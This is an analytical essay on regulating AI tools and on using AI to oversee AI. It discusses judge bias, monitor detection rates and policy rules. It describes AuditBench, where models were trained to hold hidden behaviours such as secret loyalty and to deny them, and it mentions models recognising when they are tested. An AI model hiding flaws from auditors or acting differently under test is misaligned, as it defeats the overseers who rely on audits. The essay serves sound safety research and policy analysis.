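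A firm could instead qualify a whole procedure, with a fixed model version, harness, set of instructions and number of runs. It might require the procedure to find at least 80% of the missing length checks planted in a program in 30 runs. The firm would need a separate figure for each important kind of fault, because a good average can hide a kind the model never finds. It would also need to repeat the procedure on fresh code, since 30 runs on one program show little about how the model does on another.

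New versions of a tool are a problem for any approval scheme. When a vendor changes a qualified aviation tool, the firm has to analyse the effects and verify the tool again where necessary. ISO 26262 lets carmakers use a tool's past record as evidence, but only for the same version. This is manageable for a compiler that changes every year or two, but the code review model that Yang and colleagues tested in February 2026 had a much better successor by July. A model could therefore be out of date before a nine-month accreditation was finished.

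The testing itself needn't take nine months. Galea Curmi and Wilde recorded that running their best model once over some 150 files cost about $105, so 30 runs would cost about $3,000. Preparing good faults and checking the results would cost more, but one body could do most of that work for a whole industry and reuse the method for each new version.

Aviation regulators have only begun to adapt to AI. In a 2024 roadmap, the FAA distinguished systems that stop learning before use from those that keep learning in operation, and planned to introduce AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. EASA published its first detailed regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025, covering machine learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. Both documents focus on AI used in aviation itself, so they are less useful to a firm that wants a language model's clean report to replace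 part of its software testing. DO-330 remains the natural starting point for such a firm.

### Whether approval keeps better tools out

The Forum for Aeronautical Software wrote its paper in reply to the drone industry's complaint that qualification limits the use of helpful tools and holds back innovation. It answered that DO-330 looks more daunting than it is, since most tools need only TQL-5 and many need no qualification. The forum belongs to the organisations that publish these documents, so it has some interest in defending them. A count of objectives also doesn't show how long they take to meet. The paper's main point is still sound, because firms can use an unqualified tool from the first day if they keep their other checks.

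The objection is much stronger against rules that make firms use a tool from an approved list. Suppose a bank's developers introduce 100 bugs a month, and the bank can afford only one AI reviewer. At the rates Yang and colleagues measured, the February model would catch about 48 a month and the July model about 72. If the July model took six months to be approved, the bank would catch roughly 145 fewer bugs in that time than it could have. It might do better to buy the newer model and explain why to the regulator.

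A long approval period can make this worse. Ofcom's feasibility study discusses a four-year accreditation, and one option is to tie it to a specific version of the tool. A significantly updated version would need a new accreditation before Ofcom could require it, while the old version would remain eligible. Ofcom could then require a three-year-old tool but not its much better successor. Four years might suit a tool that compares images with a list of known ones, but it is far too long for a language model.

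One respondent also feared that accreditation would leave services with few suppliers, inflated costs and little chance to switch. Ofcom replied that applying is voluntary, that it kept the standards modest, and that it will let services choose between accredited tools where more than one is suitable. These measures may help, but expensive approval tends to favour large suppliers. With vulnerability scanners, that could push an industry towards a few tools that miss the same flaws.

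Dropping approval altogether would be a mistake, because a new version can be better overall but worse at finding some kinds of fault. A regulator could let firms add any new tool immediately, but require a recent test of the tool on planted faults before a firm uses it to replace another check. The firm would have to pay for both checks during the tests, which may be a real burden for a small broker, but waiting for permission to use the new tool would reduce protection far more.

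## Using AI to check other AI systems

AI developers have to decide how far to rely on AI tools when they test their own products. These tools include models that grade another model's answers, auditing agents that question a model to look for flaws its developer doesn't know about, and monitors that watch an agent at work and raise an alarm if it does something it shouldn't.

Developers use models to check other models mainly because there is too much for people to read. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that programmers paid by OpenAI took a median of about 50 minutes to review each short piece of code from ChatGPT. At that rate, 1,000 reviews would take more than 800 hours. Audits involve even more work. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used about 11,600 separate investigations to compare 13 sets of auditing tools. At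 one a day, they would take one person some 47 working years.

Developers also worry that people will be unable to judge AI models' answers. In 2024, OpenAI's researchers expected that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to assess models' work reliably.

### A model trained to criticise code

In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find errors in ChatGPT's code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, then described each bug as if they had caught it in review. To keep the bugs hard to find, OpenAI asked them to check that an existing AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several reviews of the same code without knowing who or what had written them, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write the kind of review they rated highly.

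Raters preferred the critic's reviews to those written by people more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and 63% of the time on errors ChatGPT had made on its own. The critic also caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language. McAleese and colleagues thought that some programmers could surely beat the model, but the contractors were the people OpenAI employed to check ChatGPT's work.

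The 63% covers only errors that a person had already noticed. To look for errors that people had missed, OpenAI ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, someone re-examined the answer with the criticism to read. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without any criticism to read, only 6% received a substantially lower rating.

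Persuasion could explain part of that gap, since people may accept confident criticism too readily, and 76% of the critic's reports didn't lead to a substantially lower rating. Still, the critic probably found real errors that the first check missed.

The researchers also gave some contractors the critic's review to edit. These teams wrote much more comprehensive reviews than people working alone, but no more comprehensive than the critic's own. They did report fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic. The contractors often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own.

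So the person mostly filtered the model's output and did little to make up for what the model had missed. Tufano and colleagues found a similar pattern when developers started from GPT-4's review. If the main danger is a missed flaw, having a person review an AI checker's output may give less protection than expected.

The models in this study are now far out of date, and the programs were short and could be reviewed without looking at other files. The pattern in how people used the reviews may be less outdated than the scores, and testing for it again would take few resources.

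### Judges that make the same mistakes

An AI judge can also miss an error because it would have made the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favour models that make similar mistakes to their own. In the study, 39 models answered 8,707 hard questions, once with a list of possible answers and once without. Nine models then marked the answers given without a list as right or wrong, with no answer key.

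To measure similarity, the researchers used the multiple-choice answers, and they had to allow for overlap that would happen by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, even if their errors are unrelated. They therefore match on 82% of questions by chance. An older measure, error consistency, takes the observed match and asks how much of the remaining room it fills:

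*k* = (observed match − chance match) / (1 − chance match)

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, *k* is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means the models are always right or wrong together. Goel and colleagues' stricter version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gave to each answer.

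Every AI judge gave higher marks to models more like itself. The average correlation between similarity and marks was 0.84. Much of this correlation arises because good models resemble good judges and also deserve good marks. After the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

One judge, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, made by Meta. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The judge ranked the two models in the wrong order and gave both far too high a mark, though the gap in marks is only a rough guide because the two versions of the test aren't equally hard.

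An AI judge can favour another model without anything like loyalty, simply because the two make the same mistakes. Suppose a judge and two other models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge approves any answer that matches its own. The first model gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 15 of the judge's 20 mistakes, and the second does so on only 5. The judge will approve more of the first model's answers, even though the two models are equally accurate.

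| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong answers that the judge rejects | 5 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Correct answers that the judge rejects | 5 | 15 |
| Score the judge gives | 90 | 70 |

The two models are equally good, but the judge detects three times as many of the second model's errors. A developer who used this judge to choose between them would pick the first model, because the judge detects fewer of its errors.

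Buying an AI judge from a different company doesn't fully prevent favoritism. Goel and colleagues found that judges favored any model that made mistakes similar to their own, even one from another family. Among 130 models from a public leaderboard, they also found that the errors of more capable models overlapped more, even when they compared only models from different developers. Kim and colleagues later found the same tendency in other data.

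The judges were fairly small, openly available models from 2024, and the questions had definite answers. A much stronger judge might know enough to avoid most of these mistakes. The result is also a correlation. A clean test of causation would make a model less similar to its judge without changing its ability, but nobody has yet worked out how to do this. The trend is still discouraging, because developers will rely on AI judges most when the models are too capable for people to check.

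A model also gains less from training on another model's answers when the two are similar, because those answers contain less that is new to it. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, with larger gains on tasks where the two models had differed more before training.

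### Auditing agents and planted flaws

In 2025 Anthropic built agents that investigate a model by themselves, and tested them on models with planted flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, made 56 flawed models for *AuditBench*. They point out that the earlier studies had only a handful in total, too few to show which methods work in general.

The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3, one of Meta's models, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Half of the copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each copy not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

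The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with each flawed model and, in most versions of the test, use one additional tool. After a fixed amount of work, it made ten guesses about what was wrong, and another model decided whether any of them was right. The agent investigated each flawed model 16 times with each set of tools.

| What the agent could use | Runs with a correct guess |
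|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, and text continued from many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat, and user messages generated in the same way | 53.2% |
| Chat, and summaries from Petri, an earlier auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat, and an adjustment to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

An extra tool could make the agent considerably worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence when tested by themselves but didn't help the agent. The agent might hardly use the tool, fail to find the evidence among the noise, or see the evidence and draw no conclusion from it. A vendor's test of an auditing tool by itself can therefore be a poor guide to how much it helps in practice, as with the early studies of mammography software.

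The 58.0% success rate also averages over large differences between groups of models. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. Since all four groups were the same size, its average on the two trained on conversations must have been about 31%. The 14 behaviours were the same in both cases, and only the way the researchers planted them differed.

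That difference greatly affects how much a clean audit should reassure a regulator. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of a serious hidden flaw, and someone can reliably weed out the agent's wrong guesses. By the formula in the first section, a clean audit lowers the chance to about 6% at the detection rate for models trained on documents, but only to about 23% at the rate for models trained on conversations. Nobody knows which rate, if either, is close to the rate for flaws that arise by accident when a company trains a real model.

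Ruling out the wrong guesses would also take work, because even a successful run could include nine of them. Every model in the main test had a flaw, so the results can't show how often the agent would convincingly accuse a sound model of having one.

The evidence is weaker than the number of runs suggests, because the 896 runs with each set of tools covered only 14 hidden behaviours. These were not a random sample, but even if they had been, an auditor that found all 14 could still miss up to about 19% of all hidden behaviours. The researchers also developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, so the scores for some behaviours may be a little high.

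Combining methods can help. With chat alone, the agent identified a model's hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but its excessive deference to users in only 17. With Petri's summaries, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. If the two kinds of run are independent, a developer who did one of each would find the concern for animal welfare about 97% of the time and the deference about 74%. Petri's summaries would therefore be worth having as a second check, even though they lowered the agent's overall score. Littlewood and Miller predicted this benefit from checkers with different strengths, but Sheshadri and colleagues chose these two behaviours because the contrast was large.

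A stronger auditor than Haiku might do much better, and anyone with the budget can test this because *AuditBench* is public. A stronger model might also be better at hiding a flaw than a copy of Llama that researchers trained to play that role.

### How this differs from testing software

When a language model reports a memory fault in a program, an error detector can often confirm it within seconds, but there is no such detector for a model's secret loyalty. In *AuditBench*, the researchers knew the correct answer because they had planted it, but they still needed a model to judge whether the agent's guesses matched. Goel and colleagues had an answer key but withheld it from the judges because there often isn't one in real use.

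A developer can partly confirm a flaw once an auditor has suggested it. Sheshadri and colleagues put each of their models through 50 situations designed to bring out its behaviour and counted how often the behaviour appeared. If an auditor suspects that a model favours one country, the developer can write 50 such situations and check whether it does. But this method can't find flaws that nobody has suspected.

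Unlike an ordinary program, the model may also recognise that it is being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, discusses Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of test recognition than before.

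### Where developers say matters stand

Anthropic has tried to avoid some of these problems by examining a model's internal activity as well as what it writes. This activity consists of long lists of numbers that people can't easily read. Earlier tools taught the company's researchers a lot, but their output was also hard to interpret. In May, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method for turning these numbers into ordinary text.

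In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team described a change of direction. The team has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and will concentrate on safety work that can pay off within 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on them in production. But the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

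In *AuditBench*, a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders, an older method that breaks the activity into separate features, added little. But none of the tools that look inside the model did as well as the best tools that used only its text.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in appearing careful, but no obvious reason to understate how well its own monitors work. A regulator should hesitate to ask other companies to rely on such monitors as their main defence if a company that builds them and has full access to its own models won't do so.

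### What the rules and proposals require

As far as their published terms show, none of the main rules and proposals for checking advanced AI requires developers to use a specific AI tool. They call for testing, auditing or oversight, and let whoever does that work choose whether to use AI.

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, under an order that the White House announced the same day in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The original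 commitments had no dates.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the first deadlines, which the White House published in early December. By 31 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

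A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The dated commitments also don't specify what the auditor should test or how well its methods must work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. The question is fair, although Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who can do this work. The card payment scheme at least had a laboratory test its vendors' scanners, though this testing was not enough.

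Each company also hires its own auditor, so it has the same reason as a merchant to choose a lenient one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of the whole field. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

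In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing progress so that risk prevention could keep up, and proposed giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. Anthropic has since begun working with some. Evaluators with that access could see whether a monitor was switched on, how many alarms staff had ignored and which tests the company had left out of its report, all of which a single audit might miss. But they will also have to rely on AI for much of their reading, so their presence doesn't show how good the AI tools are.

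Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Of these texts, it comes closest to requiring a particular tool, though it currently leaves the choice to developers. If auditing agents became standard practice, the European Commission could argue that a developer without one had fallen behind the state of the art.

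Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its safety chapter lists red-teaming, benchmarks and simulations as examples of suitable evaluation methods. It says evaluations should be valid and reproducible, and that qualified outsiders should normally carry out some of them. It makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers who can't find a suitable evaluator. The validity requirement should rule out tests that miss most flaws, but the code doesn't set a minimum detection rate.

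American law requires less. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and use outside assessors, but it doesn't prescribe the tools. In October 2026, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

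| Rule or proposal | Force | Who checks | AI tools | Evidence that the checks work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, with December dates | Voluntary | Internal team, hired auditor, board committee | None in the dated commitments | None in the dated commitments |
| Amodei's plan | Proposal | Developer, outside testers, evaluators inside the company | None among the five elements | None among the five elements |
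| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law | Developer | "State of the art" tools, kind not named | Not specified |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Developer, and usually outsiders | Left to the developer | Validity and reproducibility, but no detection rate |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Developer, with any outside assessors disclosed | Left to the developer | Not specified |

### The case for requiring AI monitors

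The best argument for requiring AI tools is that people can read only a tiny share of what agents do. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful, and its staff have time to examine 1,000. If the staff choose actions at random and never misjudge one, they will find a harmful action about once every ten days.

Even a mediocre monitor can be very valuable here. One that detects half of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones would produce about 10,050 alarms a day, 50 of them correct. The staff could still examine only 1,000 of these, but they would find about five harmful actions a day, 50 times as many as without the monitor.

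The staff would still miss 45 of the actions the monitor had correctly flagged. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.1%, they would have only about 1,050 alarms to read and could find most of these actions. If the monitor's detection rate doubled instead, they would find about ten. A rule that only required a monitor would not set either rate.

Competition is another reason to require monitoring. Monitoring costs money and can slow an agent down, so a company that drops it may be able to sell a faster product for less. A common rule would remove that advantage. The rule would matter most for developers other than the six that signed the accord, since these others may do little monitoring of their own.

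A rule could also help researchers by creating demand for better monitors, though it would create demand for cheap ones as well.

The main objection is that the technology is too unsettled to name in a rule. If a rule in 2025 had required developers to look inside their models, a company could have complied by using sparse autoencoders, which barely helped the agent in *AuditBench*, or the honesty adjustment, which would have made its audits worse. Coglianese and Lazer argued that a technology should be stable before regulators require it, and Anthropic's team changed its priorities on the subject just this month.

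Requiring AI monitors could also produce a monoculture. A developer would probably use its own best model as the monitor, because the model is capable and cheap to use, and the company's secrets stay in-house. But that model may well share blind spots with the agents it monitors. Smaller developers might then buy monitors built on the same few models.

### The case for requiring evidence

Regulators could instead let developers choose their own checks and require them to show how well those checks work. For an AI monitor or auditor, developers would report at least three figures: how many planted flaws it finds, how often it wrongly flags a sound model or a harmless action, and how many flaws get past all of the developer's checks together.

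The share of flaws that get past every check is less familiar than each check's detection rate, and a developer can't calculate it from those rates alone. Suppose an audit finds 60 of 100 planted flaws, a monitor catches 50 and staff notice 30. If the three miss flaws independently, 14 will get past all of them. If the audit finds every flaw that the monitor and staff catch, 40 will.

Requiring this evidence would also push developers to choose different kinds of checker, without the regulator having to decide which. If a monitor from another company caught ten of the 40, the developer could see how much it added. That would be a better test of the monitor's independence than which company made it, given what Goel and colleagues found about models from different developers.

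There are also serious objections to testing AI auditors on deliberately planted flaws. Nobody may know how to plant the flaws that matter most. *AuditBench* found detection rates from about 31% to 85% for the same flaws, depending on how the researchers planted them, so a developer could choose the method that produces the highest rate and report a true but misleading number. A company could also improve its score by training its auditor on a public collection of flawed models.

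An independent body could reduce these problems by using several different methods to plant secret flaws in models. Results from altered copies of Llama may not carry over to a much stronger model, so the body would need a copy of each developer's model, or at least to be able to train one inside the company. Developers guard their models closely and may resist. Evaluators with the same access as employees, which Amodei proposes, could do the work without taking anything out of the company.

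Secrecy also limits how independent a monitor can be. A monitor sees everything an agent does, including customers' data and the company's own research, so OpenAI is unlikely to let Google's model watch its agents. OpenAI could avoid sharing this data by running an openly available model on its own computers. Its blind spots might differ more from the agents' than those of another OpenAI model would, but it would probably also be weaker.

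Evidence of how well a monitor works is expensive to gather, and requiring it before a developer could use any monitor would leave agents unmonitored in the meantime. Under a rule like the one for aviation tools, a developer would need the evidence only when it wanted to use a lack of alerts from the monitor as a reason to cut human review, shorten an audit or give an agent more freedom.

A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring developers to monitor a minimum share of their agents' actions, by any method, and then requiring evidence before anyone relied on the result. In practice, the monitoring would have to use AI. The minimum share would be hard to set, because a company could cover every action with a monitor that detects almost nothing.

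The six companies are due to have minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January, which gives them a chance to start before any law requires it. They could commit to publishing the three figures for each AI monitor they use, and could give their new auditors a set of flawed models that the monitoring teams have never seen.
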